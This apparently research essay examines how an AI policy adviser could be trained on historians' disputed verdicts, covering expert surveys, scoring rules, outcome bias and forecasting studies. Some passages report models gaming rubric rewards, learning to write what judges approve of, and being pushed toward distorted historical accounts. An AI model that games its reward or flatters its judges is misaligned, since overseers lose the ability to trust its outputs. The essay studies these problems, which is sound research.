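Historians came closest to agreeing about the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which 87.9% placed among the ten worst decisions. The next most frequent choice, American support for the overthrow of Iran's prime minister in 1953, appeared on 51.1% of the lists. More historians listed the bombing of Nagasaki (28.8%) than the bombing of Hiroshima three days earlier (18.5%).

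These percentages can understate disagreement because historians could choose only ten decisions for each list. Nearly three quarters did not mention the missile crisis, and some of them may have thought Kennedy reckless. The published figures also contain small errors. The percentages imply 313 responses, but the Council reports 331 lists of worst decisions, and two decisions are shown with 23 points each but no selections.

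Survey respondents were asked which decisions had helped or harmed the country, not whether the decisions were sensible given what officials knew. This is a more serious problem for a trainer because the answers may contain the outcome bias that psychologists have measured. Good judgment can also be harder to recognize after a success. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation About the Best and Worst U.S. Foreign Policy Decisions* notes that people can overlook the careful management of the Soviet collapse because a peaceful ending seems inevitable in hindsight.

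The phrase "interests and values" also combines aims that can conflict. Duck of Minerva's *The Best and Worst of U.S. Foreign Policy(?)* (2026) finds it striking that historians praised the Louisiana Purchase, which gave the United States a vast inhabited territory, while placing the Indian Removal Act of 1830 among the worst decisions. A historian can defend both verdicts by treating the purchase mainly as a gain for the country and the removal mainly as a wrong to the people it expelled. An AI trained on these verdicts would have to guess which standard applied to each.

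Economic historians have answered more specific questions. In *Where Is There Consensus Among American Economic Historians?*, Whaples (1995) sent 40 propositions to 178 members of the Economic History Association, about half of them economists and half historians, and 48% replied. They could agree, agree with provisos or disagree. Whaples counted a consensus against a proposition if at least two thirds disagreed, and in favour if no more than a third did. By that rule, both groups reached the same consensus on 17 of the 40. They were almost unanimous on some propositions, with 98% of the economists and 95% of the historians rejecting the idea that slavery was economically dying on the eve of the Civil War, for example.

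The questions about the Great Depression show how much depends on wording:

| Proposition | Economists who disagreed | Historians who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Monetary forces were the primary cause of the Depression | 52% | 66% |
| New Deal policies, taken as a whole, lengthened and deepened it | 51% | 74% |
| The Fed had the power to stop the banking collapse, and proper action would have eased the contraction | 25% | 22% |
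| The Smoot-Hawley Tariff of 1930 made it worse | 14% | 15% |

Economists split almost evenly on the New Deal, which combined dozens of programmes, but agreed fairly well about the tariff. Most respondents also accepted a large counterfactual claim about the Fed, though more than half of them wanted provisos. Whaples thought the debate over the Depression's causes might never end. A trainer may not need it to end, because a verdict on a single decision can be secure while the wider causes of events remain in dispute.

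Judgments also depend on which experts are asked. Two thirds of the economists agreed, at least with provisos, that competition among white employers and landowners helped to protect black Southerners from coercion after the Civil War, but only 22% of the historians did. Whaples attributes a recurring difference between the groups to the economists' greater faith in competitive markets. An adviser trained on an answer key written by one profession would learn that profession's assumptions.

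Polls on recent policy also show more agreement about a policy's effects than about whether it was worthwhile. In 2014 the University of Chicago asked its panel of prominent economists about the American stimulus law of 2009. Nearly all of those who answered agreed that it had lowered unemployment by the end of 2010, while about two thirds thought its benefits would exceed its costs. Greater disagreement on the second question is understandable, because answering it requires forecasting the costs of later taxes and judging how much they matter. American economists have also answered lists of general propositions about once a decade since 1976, but most of the propositions concern economic theory and current policy, so these surveys provide few verdicts on past decisions.

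Repeated rankings of presidents show that a verdict can change even when the outcome does not. Dwight Eisenhower ranked in the lower half in Arthur Schlesinger Sr.'s 1962 poll of historians and fifth in C-SPAN's 2021 survey. Much of the improvement followed the opening of his papers in the 1970s, which showed that he had controlled policy far more than it had appeared. Ulysses Grant rose from 33rd to 20th in C-SPAN's surveys between 2000 and 2021, while Andrew Jackson fell from 13th to 22nd. New documents explain less of these changes. Historians had come to give more weight to Grant's protection of freed slaves and to Jackson's removal of Native Americans. An answer key based on the 2000 rankings would already be out of date, and one based on the 2021 rankings may become so too.

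### How models choose between rival accounts

A language model has been trained on many of these competing histories, and may favour one without mentioning the others. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested a related problem in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, using HistoricalMisinfo, a collection of 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. For each event they wrote a factual account based on mainstream scholarship, and a "revisionist" account based on a distortion that a government or political movement had promoted. One event is China's invasion of Vietnam in 1979, which official Chinese accounts call a "self-defensive counterattack".

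The researchers turned each event into 11 writing tasks, including a textbook chapter, a museum label and a policy brief, and gave the resulting 5,500 prompts to five mid-sized models. Three other language models then judged, by majority vote, whether each response was closer to the factual account. In a second round, the researchers used prompts to push the models toward the distorted account, for instance by asking them to defend a country against false accusations. The table gives the share of responses that the judges did not place closer to the factual account.

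| Model | Neutral prompts | Prompts that pushed for the distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

Under neutral prompts, the models endorsed a distortion outright in only 0.8% to 4.2% of the responses that failed the first test. More often they softened or left out the worst facts, or presented the two accounts as equally valid. Social media posts, museum labels, debates and commemorative speeches had the highest failure rates, while fact checks and textbook chapters had some of the lowest.

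The failure rate also varied by country. It was 38.4% for Guinea and 11.4% for Germany, with at least 50 events for each. Ortu and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from fewer good English-language sources on some countries. If so, an adviser would tend to be least reliable on the histories its English-speaking users know least about.

The one-sided speeches in the second column of results may not reflect what the models believe, because the models may just have been following instructions. In an adviser, though, following instructions is part of the danger, because a minister who asks for a brief supporting the official version of a past war will probably get one and may then treat it as independent support. The models tested were also fairly small, and larger current ones might resist such requests more often.

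Some answers count as failures even though they support neither account of an event. When asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957, one model described a dam breach that never happened. The researchers had in mind the explosion of a nuclear waste tank at Kyshtym, which Soviet officials had hidden or played down.

The judging seems reasonably consistent. Five people independently marked 30 responses, and the model judges' majority verdict matched the human majority's 86.2% of the time. But no professional historians helped write the accounts or check the answers, and 84% of the events came from seven countries.

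HistoricalMisinfo mostly tests whether a model can resist propaganda, which is easier to score than a dispute between scholars. Historians use "revisionist" more broadly. Lukacs (2000) opens *Was his war really necessary?*, a review of Parker's later book on Churchill, by remarking that "History is revisionist", since historians can always reconsider an old case. Taylor and Parker were both revisionists in that sense, and neither denied that an event had happened.

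The benchmark's scoring would work badly for a case like Munich. It fails a response that gives two accounts equal weight, which is right when one of them denies the Kyshtym disaster. But if the benchmark used Churchill's account of Munich as the factual one, it would also fail a response that presented Churchill and Taylor as serious rivals, even though that response would describe the scholarship better than Churchill's account alone.

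## How disputed verdicts can be used in training

A trainer who wants to score advice by historians' verdicts needs a rule for cases like Munich, where historians disagree. Developers of systems that detect hate speech or irony face the same problem, because annotators, the people who label their training examples, often label the same text differently. Most methods for handling such disagreement come from that work, and nearly all tests of them use short texts or pictures, not policy decisions.

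### Dropping disputed cases or taking the majority

The simplest rule is to keep only the cases on which historians agree. This could discard more than half the material, since the economists and historians in Whaples's survey reached the same consensus on only 17 of 40 propositions. The remaining cases are also unusual. Historians agree about the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly because it went so badly, and a model trained on many such cases may learn that a bad outcome proves a bad decision. It would also learn that policy questions have clear answers. Cases on which historians agree are more useful as a minimum test, because an adviser that gets them wrong probably has a serious fault.

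Taking the majority verdict keeps every case but discards the disagreement. Suppose seven of ten historians judge a naval blockade right and three judge it wrong. The trainer marks the blockade as right, just as if all ten had approved. If the reward is 1 for the marked answer and 0 for any other, the model gains by becoming certain of the marked answer. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on training models to make decisions, explains that the expected reward equals the probability the model gives to that answer, so it is highest when the model puts all its probability there.

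### The arithmetic of a 70–30 split

The trainer can instead ask the model for p, the probability that a historian from the panel would approve of the blockade, and score p against each historian's verdict separately. With seven approvals and three disapprovals, the average Brier score is:

0.7 × (p − 1)² + 0.3 × p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

| Stated probability | Average score against the ten verdicts | Score against the majority verdict |
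|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Lower scores are better, so scoring against the individual verdicts favours a model that reports the split, while scoring against the majority verdict favours one that claims certainty. No answer can score below 0.21 against the individual verdicts. That 0.21 comes from the historians' disagreement, not the model's error, so a trainer should not expect more training to remove it. Scoring p directly against 0.7 removes it without changing how the answers rank.

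The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules, which in theory all give a model the same incentive to state the true probability. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, used five of them to train models to forecast real events. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, while the one trained on a logarithmic score was better calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies. The models differed less in overall accuracy. A trainer who works with verdicts should therefore try more than one rule.

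A panel of ten also gives only a rough estimate of opinion in the profession. If 70% of all historians approve, the share who approve in a random panel of ten has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

### What tests of training on the split have found

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of target on three sets of examples: pairs of sentences that may or may not contradict each other, texts that people had rated for politeness, and pictures that are hard to classify. On all three, models trained on the full split of annotators' answers matched that split more closely. The distance from it fell by 13% for the sentence pairs, 16% for politeness and 32% for the pictures, an average of about 20%, although the paper's summary gives 32%. Accuracy in predicting the majority answer rose from 51.8% to 55.3% for the sentence pairs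 and did not change significantly for the other two sets.

Historians' panels will usually be much smaller than the hundred annotators who judged each sentence pair. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compares two ways of training on a few votes. One trains the model on the share of votes each answer received. The other shows it a single annotator's vote at a time, changing the vote with each pass through the data. The paper proves that, for a logarithmic score, both methods push the model towards the same answer on average. On a set of 10,000 pictures, the two performed about equally well when every vote was available, and both did far better than training on the majority label. With only 5 to 50 votes per picture, single votes did better in all 12 comparisons. The evidence for that advantage is weak, because each comparison used only five training runs and none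 is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. But keeping each historian's verdict separate takes no extra work and lets a trainer use either method.

Other results are less encouraging. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma et al., 2021), the survey that much of this work builds on, found that training on the split was the best method when there was substantial data and many high-quality annotators had judged each item. Otherwise, a mixture of the split and a single correct answer usually gave the best accuracy. A collection of policy cases will rarely meet those conditions. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexist comments in Arabic, training on the split had more effect on which comments the models matched the annotators on than on how closely they matched them overall. The models were also only slightly better than a simple word-based method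 at identifying the comments people disagreed about.

Reinforcement learning may make a model worse at predicting disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models predict what share of people would call a post hateful, see a given emotion in it or prefer one chatbot's answer to another's. On the most disputed items, models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with a single correct answer beat comparable models in only 9 of 50 comparisons. In the 40 examples the researchers read, these models' outputs mostly relied on everyone applying the instructions in the same way, while the other models' outputs took account of people's different backgrounds.

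This matters for an adviser that learns mainly from forecasts, because a model can be well calibrated without knowing how much people disagree. Ni and colleagues give the example of an item that 60% of people label one way and 40% the other. A model that picks the majority label with complete confidence has no calibration error, yet it misses the disagreement. In the same study, small models trained on thousands of human labels did better than the best large language models on several of the tests, which suggests that such labels can help a good deal. Verdicts on policy are much scarcer, and even the Council on Foreign Relations' large survey of historians covered only 120 decisions.

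### What the split leaves out

Even a perfect prediction of how historians would split only describes their opinions, and an official can't tell from it what to do. If the adviser predicts that 70% of historians would approve of the blockade, a minister will probably take the figure as the chance that the blockade will work.

Counting votes also leaves out how much each judge thinks is at stake. Suppose the seven historians who approve think the blockade was 1 point better than the alternative on a common scale, while the three who disapprove think it was 10 points worse because it risked a nuclear war. If each historian's view is equally credible, the average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, and the minority's advice is the safer choice. An adviser that bases its recommendation on the larger share of votes would still recommend the blockade.

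The reward is also once again a form of approval, this time from historians. They are better judges than the official who asked the question because they have no half-formed plan they want endorsed, but a model can still learn to write what they like.

Merging a split verdict also hides whether the same people disagree each time. The three critics of the blockade might object to every use of force, or they might have specific doubts about this one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for facts about the judges that affect their answers but that the model can't see. Its method predicts a range of values for each answer instead of a single one, so a wide range can reveal that something is hidden. The range can't show who holds which view because, as *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out, methods of this kind merge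 the judges separately for every item and so lose track of people who hold the same view throughout.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that models annotators separately, learning to predict how each one would label a new example. The developer decides how many seats on a jury go to each kind of annotator. The system repeatedly draws annotators to fill those seats and combines their predicted answers into a ruling that the user can inspect. An official could use such a system to see, for example, that the diplomatic historians on the panel would approve of a plan and the economic historians would not.

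Researchers tested the main step in a 2025 competition, where teams predicted both the overall split and each annotator's own answer on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and the relation between sentences (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*) gave a language model ten past answers from each annotator, had it predict that person's next answer, and added up the predictions to estimate the split. Their estimates were competitive with those of other teams. Ten verdicts from one historian are realistic to collect, but a view on sarcasm is simpler than a view on appeasement, so predicting how A. J. P. Taylor would judge a new crisis may well take more than ten of his past judgments.

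### Verdicts with conditions attached

Historians often disagree about a choice because they disagree about a fact or an aim behind it. The trainer can include the disputed fact or aim in the question as an assumption, as in "Was the blockade of Cuba right if the aim was to remove the missiles without a war and the Soviet Union would have answered an air strike with force?"

Suppose all ten historians accept the aim. Nine judge the blockade right if they assume the adversary would have retaliated after an air strike, but only one does if they assume it would have backed down. The original 70–30 split then comes almost entirely from different beliefs about the adversary. Under either assumption the split is 90–10, so the part of the Brier score that no model can remove falls from 0.21 to 0.09, and the model learns more from each verdict.

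In the reservoir case, the condition that the verdict depends on can be stated as a number. On the original figures, releasing the water was right if the chance of a storm was above 40 ÷ 500, or 8%. Giving the farmers' losses four times the weight raises that threshold to 32%. The forecast chance was 30%, so the release was right under the first weighting and wrong under the second, and the model can learn exactly why two historians reach opposite verdicts.

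An adviser trained this way could give an official a recommendation for each condition and a forecast of which condition holds. The official can replace the forecast if the intelligence service has better information, and can choose the aim, which is the official's job. The trainer can use the Brier score to grade forecasts of how adversaries react wherever the record shows the reaction.

The conditions have to refer to what officials could reasonably believe on the decision date. A condition should read "right if Kennedy had good reason to expect retaliation" rather than "right if Khrushchev would have retaliated", which a historian might try to settle from the Soviet archives. The method also requires many judgments. Munich needs at least three conditions: whether a firm alliance would have deterred Hitler, whether Britain and France were better placed to fight in 1938 than in 1939, and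 how much the fate of the Czechs counted. With two possibilities for each, ten historians would have to make 80 judgments for this one case, and some would refuse to judge combinations they find absurd. The adviser could also learn to keep adding conditions and never commit to a verdict. Requiring it to give a probability for each condition makes that harder.

The closest existing test is *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning. In 150 of its dilemmas, the model has to reason within one of five ethical theories, and experts wrote the marking criteria strictly within that theory. Performance varied by theory, and the models did relatively well with a utilitarian theory, which judges acts by their consequences, and with Kant's theory of duty. A policy adviser could be similarly uneven, arguing well from national security and poorly from minority rights. These dilemmas vary only the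 values, though, and don't cover the dispute over what an adversary would have done.

### Scoring the reasoning by a rubric

A trainer can also leave the choice unscored and mark the reasoning against a rubric, a list of things that good advice on the case should or should not contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the ordinary right-or-wrong reward as a rubric with a single item. With several items, a common formula is:

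reward = (weights of the good points present + weights of the faults avoided) ÷ total weight

For a case dated October 1962, a rubric might give 3 points for warning that local commanders could fire without orders, 2 for considering how Khrushchev could retreat without humiliation, and 2 for not treating the missile count as certain. A memo that meets the first and third criteria but not the second scores (3 + 2) ÷ 7 = 0.71, whether it recommends a blockade or an air strike.

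A good rubric can be neutral between choices. For *MoReBench*, 53 specialists in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. To check for bias, experts wrote high-quality arguments for each of two opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The arguments for one side scored 0.53 on average and those for the other 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. Thirty cases are too few to rule out a small bias, but the result suggests that a rubric could reward Churchill's and Taylor's best arguments about equally.

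Flaws in a rubric matter more in training than in testing, because the model learns whatever earns points. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions. A second model marked the answers, and three stronger models rechecked the marks. The share of newly earned medical points that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak marker, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. In about a third of all wrongly awarded points, the criterion asked for several things and the answer contained only some of them.

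Better marking did not solve the whole problem. Even with the strong marker, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who rated the answers without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A policy adviser might similarly learn to write memos that mention every consideration without weighing them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the criteria at each training step, so that the model is not always trained against the same list. That may make the rubric harder to exploit, but a memo that mentions everything would still score well on any part of the list.

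Rubrics can also favor a particular choice or depend on knowledge of the outcome. A rubric that rewards caution too heavily will give the highest score to advice to do nothing. A historian might give 3 points for the warning about local commanders because a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo, which the Americans learned only decades later. Rubric writers should therefore work from the information set and be able to cite the document that made each criterion reasonable at the time. If the choice itself earns no points, the rubric also needs an item for whether the recommendation follows from the analysis. Otherwise, a model could attach any conclusion to a good memo without losing points.

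### Hiding the outcome from the judges

Whoever gives the verdict or applies the rubric should see only the information set and the advice, not what happened next. An experiment shows how much knowing the outcome can change a verdict. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) asked 191 Dutch doctors to rate the care described in four written cases. For each case, they randomly told each doctor that the patient had done badly, that the patient had done well, or nothing about the outcome. The table gives the share who called the care adequate in three of the cases.

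| Case | Doctors told of a bad outcome | Doctors told nothing | Doctors told of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the fourth case, a headache that the doctor in the story had treated very well, the outcome made no significant difference to people's judgments. Comparing the judgments with those of the group that wasn't told the outcome shows which way they moved. The earlier online repetition of the heart-operation story did not allow this comparison. In the abdominal case, nearly all the distortion came from people judging the care more harshly after hearing of a bad outcome, while in the chest-pain case, people seem to have excused poor care after hearing of a good one. A panel of historians who know how a decision turned out could make both errors.

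Withholding the outcome is safer than asking judges to ignore it. Warnings did little for Fischhoff's students and may do little for language model judges. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that earlier scores in the prompt influenced model judges. The researchers tried a warning and step-by-step reasoning with one model on one task, and neither reduced the effect. Judges should therefore not see each other's scores either.

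*Lessons from Luck* (2026) is a partial exception. In 256 invented tasks, a language model wrote a lesson from a previous run that had succeeded or failed by chance, and a fresh session of the same model then chose between two tools. When the previous run had failed by chance, adding a three-sentence note about decision quality to the lesson-writing instructions lowered the share of sessions that chose the worse tool to 7.5%. But the model could check whether the decision had been sound because the tasks included a record of each tool's reliability, and no such record exists for blockades.

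Averaging the verdicts of judges from different schools of thought makes the result depend less on any one judge's habits, such as a historian's tendency to favour firmness or negotiation. But averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share. For example, they all know how the Cuban missile crisis ended, which could bias all their verdicts in the same way.

The main objection to hiding outcomes is that any historian qualified to judge the advice will recognise the episode, so leaving the outcome out of the file changes very little. This is largely true for famous crises, but a trainer can partly address it in several ways.

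The trainer can choose judges who know the kind of problem but not the episode. A specialist in Latin American debt crises could judge advice on a Baltic bank run of the 1920s without knowing whether the bank survived. The trainer can ask the judges afterwards whether they recognised the case, and compare the scores of those who did with the scores of those who didn't. *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events*, a medical review protocol, suggests a similar comparison between studies that hid the outcome from assessors and studies that did not, because an assessor who knows that a patient later had a heart attack may rate the patient's history as more suspicious.

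Another answer is to have judges compare two memos that recommend the same option. The judge may know that the option ended in disaster, but this counts equally against both memos, so the comparison depends more on their reasoning. Knowing the outcome can still bias the comparison when only one memo happens to mention the danger that materialised.

Hindsight can't bias verdicts given before anyone knows the outcome. A trainer could ask a panel of experts to assess important decisions within days of their being made, then keep the assessments until the outcomes are known. The collection would grow slowly and couldn't include decisions from 1938 or 1962. But if the same experts assessed each decision again after learning the outcome, the trainer could also see how much their verdicts changed.

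### Who chooses the judges

The results of all these designs depend on who is on the panel. Suppose that 90% of historians in one school approve of the blockade and 20% in another do. On a panel with eight members from the first school and two from the second, an average of 76% will approve. With the numbers reversed, the average falls to 34%. The model would learn opposite lessons from the two panels, even though opinion within each school is the same.

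Even a random sample of the profession depends on someone's choice of profession and country. Of the experts who wrote the criteria for *MoReBench*, 54.7% came from the United States, 17.0% from the United Kingdom and 11.3% from Canada. One team in the 2025 competition found that, of the personal details it tried, nationality and ethnicity were the most useful for predicting how people would label a text. Judgments about July 1914 or the bombing of Hiroshima seem at least as likely to vary by nationality as judgments about sarcasm.

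Giving more weight to reliable judges does not avoid the choice. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies voting theory to AI, lists such weighting among the standard ways of merging labels. When annotators label pictures of cats, a developer can estimate each annotator's reliability from how often they agree with the others. Applied to historians, the same method would give the least weight to a minority school, however good its arguments.

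A government that trains its own adviser will be tempted to choose historians who approve of its past. If the answer key follows China's official account of its 1979 invasion of Vietnam as self-defence, for example, the model also learns that such an attack was good policy, and it may apply that lesson to the next border dispute without mentioning Vietnam. A political party could do the same on a smaller scale by choosing economists who share its view of the New Deal.

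No way of choosing the panel is neutral, but a trainer can publish each judge's name and verdicts so that others can see the effect of a different panel. The trainer can test this effect more directly by training two copies of the adviser on verdicts from two panels, giving both the same 100 briefings on new decisions, and counting how often their recommendations differ. If the recommendations differ on 30 briefings, officials should know that those 30 answers depend on who sat on the panel.

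## What training and testing on past events has shown

No published study appears to have trained an adviser on past policy decisions and then tested its advice on new ones. Researchers have trained models to forecast events, compared simulated officials with real ones, and had a simulated company make strategic choices from 1990 onwards. A high score means something different in each kind of study.

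### Training on events that have resolved

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open, gave the model news headlines from before that date and asked for a probability. The reward was minus the Brier score. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because a model that saw questions again learned the answers.

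The 1,265 test questions all had forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. A second model looked for headlines that contained later information, and the researchers dropped the questions it flagged. They also kept only questions that were due to close by the time they collected the data. Otherwise, a question such as "Will the minister resign before 2030?" could have entered the set only if the minister had already resigned.

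*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and questions about 5,120 events, which a program had generated from news reports. A separate model, which never saw the forecasts, read later news to establish what had happened. The reward was a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. The table gives Brier scores from both studies.

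| Test questions | Before training | After training | Another untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.202 (OpenAI's o1) |
| 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) |
| 500 generated from news | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.226 (Qwen3-235B) |

The 0.190 score came from combining seven forecasts by a model that had also trained on about 100,000 machine-written questions. The best single model trained on only the 10,000 real questions scored 0.199. Polymarket's prices, which are set by people betting money, were still much more accurate, scoring 0.151.

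Some of these gains may have come from learning how often such events happen. If 25% of the events in a test happen, a forecaster who always says 25% scores 0.19 without knowing anything about the individual events. Before training, Qwen3-32B did barely better than always saying 50%, so it could have improved a lot through simple corrections of this kind.

Memorized answers are a less likely explanation for the improvement. *Future-as-Label* used only training events that resolved after the model's cutoff. The training forecasts begin in July 2024 and Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, so this safeguard works only if the model's training text ended many months before its release. But the test questions start in February 2025, so their answers are less likely to be in that text.

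A common way of scaling rewards in reinforcement learning can make a model's forecasts overconfident. The model answers each question several times, and the program divides the differences between the rewards by their spread. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model answers 90% once and 100% once. If the event happens, the 100% answer has the better Brier score by 0.01. If it doesn't, the 90% answer is better by 0.19. On average, the 90% answer is better by 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01. After the division, both gaps are the same size, so training favours the 100% answer overall because it scores better nine times in ten. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues found that a model trained this way put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%.

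### How many outcomes a model needs

In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) measured how much the luck in single outcomes slows learning. Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as the percentage chance of "yes" in a weighted coin toss. Levy rewarded one copy of a small model for coming close to the answer, a second for coming close to the result of the toss (always 0 or 100), and a third only for formatting its answer correctly.

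After 512 problems, the first copy solved about 75% of them and the third about 67.5%. The copy trained on coin tosses averaged about 65%, so it had learned nothing useful from the outcomes. When Levy trained models on real questions with known outcomes, they ended up answering 50% to every question.

In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that the training divided rewards by their spread, and that this weakens the results on outcomes. The models were also small. Turtel and both sets of colleagues got clear improvements with thousands of questions and a better reward, so models can learn to forecast from outcomes. But Levy's method failed with 512 examples, which is about the number of international crises on record since 1918, so a trainer who used only crises would have about as few. Asking several questions about each crisis would help, but less than asking the same number of unrelated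 questions.

Levy had more success basing the reward on Polymarket's current price instead of the outcome. After training on up to 512 heavily traded questions, small models came closer to the market's prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. For past policy decisions, the forecasts that officials and investors made at the time could roughly substitute for market prices. Rewarding an adviser for matching those forecasts would reduce the effect of luck, but it would also teach the adviser the forecasters' errors. An adviser trained on forecasts from September 2008, for example, would learn to expect unemployment of about 6.25% the next year.

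Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that a model can earn a good reward on yes-or-no questions without sound reasoning, because a bad argument often leads to the right one of two answers. They suggest adding rewards for related sub-questions, and adding training cases based on invented events and on events that models recall poorly. For training a policy adviser, an obscure currency crisis of the 1920s would therefore be a better case than the Cuban missile crisis, which models recall well.

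### Better forecasts and better advice

This training improves predictions, but an adviser also has to turn them into a recommendation. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues train that step separately in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026). They ask a model for the probability of each outcome, then change what the outcomes are worth while keeping the evidence the same. The model should keep its probabilities and choose the action with the highest expected value. In the reservoir case, it should put the chance of a storm at 30% whatever a flood would cost. Releasing the water loses 40 million in irrigation, so the model should recommend releasing it if a flood would cost 500 million, when the expected damage is 150 million, and keeping it if a flood would cost 100 million, when the expected damage is 30 million.

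This method needs someone to state what each outcome is worth. Yamin and colleagues also include cases where that information is missing, to test whether the model detects the gap. Most past policy decisions lack it too, since cabinets seldom wrote down how many lives or votes they would trade for an alliance.

A test in a strategy game suggests that the best forecaster isn't always the best adviser. *CivWorldBench* (2026) had language models advise another model that was playing the game. Two of the advisers, Opus and Sol, scored lower than a third, Kimi, on ordinary forecasting, but their advice had a larger estimated benefit. They were better at working out what opponents believed and which way an action would change the game. For instance, Opus noticed that the player had mistaken a conditional risk of losing for a certainty, and its advice saved two cities.

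Three advisers are too few to establish a general rule. One of the paper's examples also shows how easily outcome bias gets into such comparisons. Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came. The paper presents this as costly advice, but whether it was bad advice depends on how likely the attack was.

### Matching what officials did

Other researchers have language models play historical officials and score how closely the results match the record. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) simulated the Fed's eight rate-setting meetings of 2018. Models playing committee members read reports prepared before each meeting, then debated and voted on options written by a model playing an economist. The researchers held back the staff paper that listed the real options. The simulated committee made the same decision as the real one at six of the eight meetings.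 But the Fed raised its rate at every second meeting that year, so anyone who followed that pattern would have got all eight right.

The individual votes were less accurate. Apart from Janet Yellen, who attended only one of the meetings, the simulated members voted like their real counterparts between 37.5% and 87.5% of the time. The comparison wrongly includes votes by William Dudley at four meetings held after he had retired.

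Seok and colleagues suspected that the model's training data included the Fed's records, because it correctly described what car dealers around Cleveland had reported in the late summer of 2018. When they told it to forget the September meeting, it gave mostly wrong answers about the dealers. They relied on similar instructions before every simulation. But later tests of such instructions found that a model may still have the information even when it gives wrong answers on request.

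Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FedSight AI*, built a similar system with GPT-4o and tested it on the 16 scheduled meetings of 2023 and 2024. Its best version got 15 right (93.75%), and the basic version got 14. A linear regression predicted the direction of the decision correctly only 31.25% of the time. The paper doesn't compare the system with forecasts based on futures prices, which the system's agents read two days before each meeting. Those prices implied the right decision before nearly all the meetings, so copying the forecast they implied would also have scored very well.

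OpenAI gives GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff as October 2023, so its training text may have covered six of the 16 meetings, including all four at which the Fed raised its rate. Hou and colleagues argue that making the agents reason like a committee reduces the risk of recall, but they report no test of this. A simple test would be to compare the scores for meetings before and after the cutoff.

One version of their system comes close to training on past decisions. The agents voted at earlier meetings, such as those of October 2019 and January 2022. The program then showed them the committee's actual decisions, and they recorded their mistakes as lessons for later meetings. Afterwards, individual agents voted correctly 80.63% of the time, up from 78.13%, but the system as a whole still got 14 of the 16 meetings right.

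Scoring an agent against the Fed's past decisions can teach it to repeat the Fed's mistakes. In January 2022, the Fed kept its rate near zero although consumer prices had risen 7% in a year. Its chairman, Jerome Powell, said a few months later that it would probably have been better to raise rates sooner. An agent that voted for a rise in the exercise would have learned, on seeing the Fed's actual decision, that its vote was wrong. Similarly, an adviser scored on the September 2008 meeting would get full credit for holding the rate, which Bernanke came to regard as a mistake.

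Scores for resemblance are harder to interpret in a war or crisis, where officials take many actions that can be worded in different ways. *From Script to Stage* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) simulated the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis with models playing the United States and the Soviet Union. Two automatic methods rated how similar the simulated actions were to the real ones, and they gave the same simulation 53.50 and 72.50 on a scale that appears to run to 100. The simulation ended peacefully, as the crisis did. But a supervising model could introduce a "correction event" whenever the simulation strayed from its storyline, so the peaceful ending is weak evidence of whether the players would have reached one by themselves.

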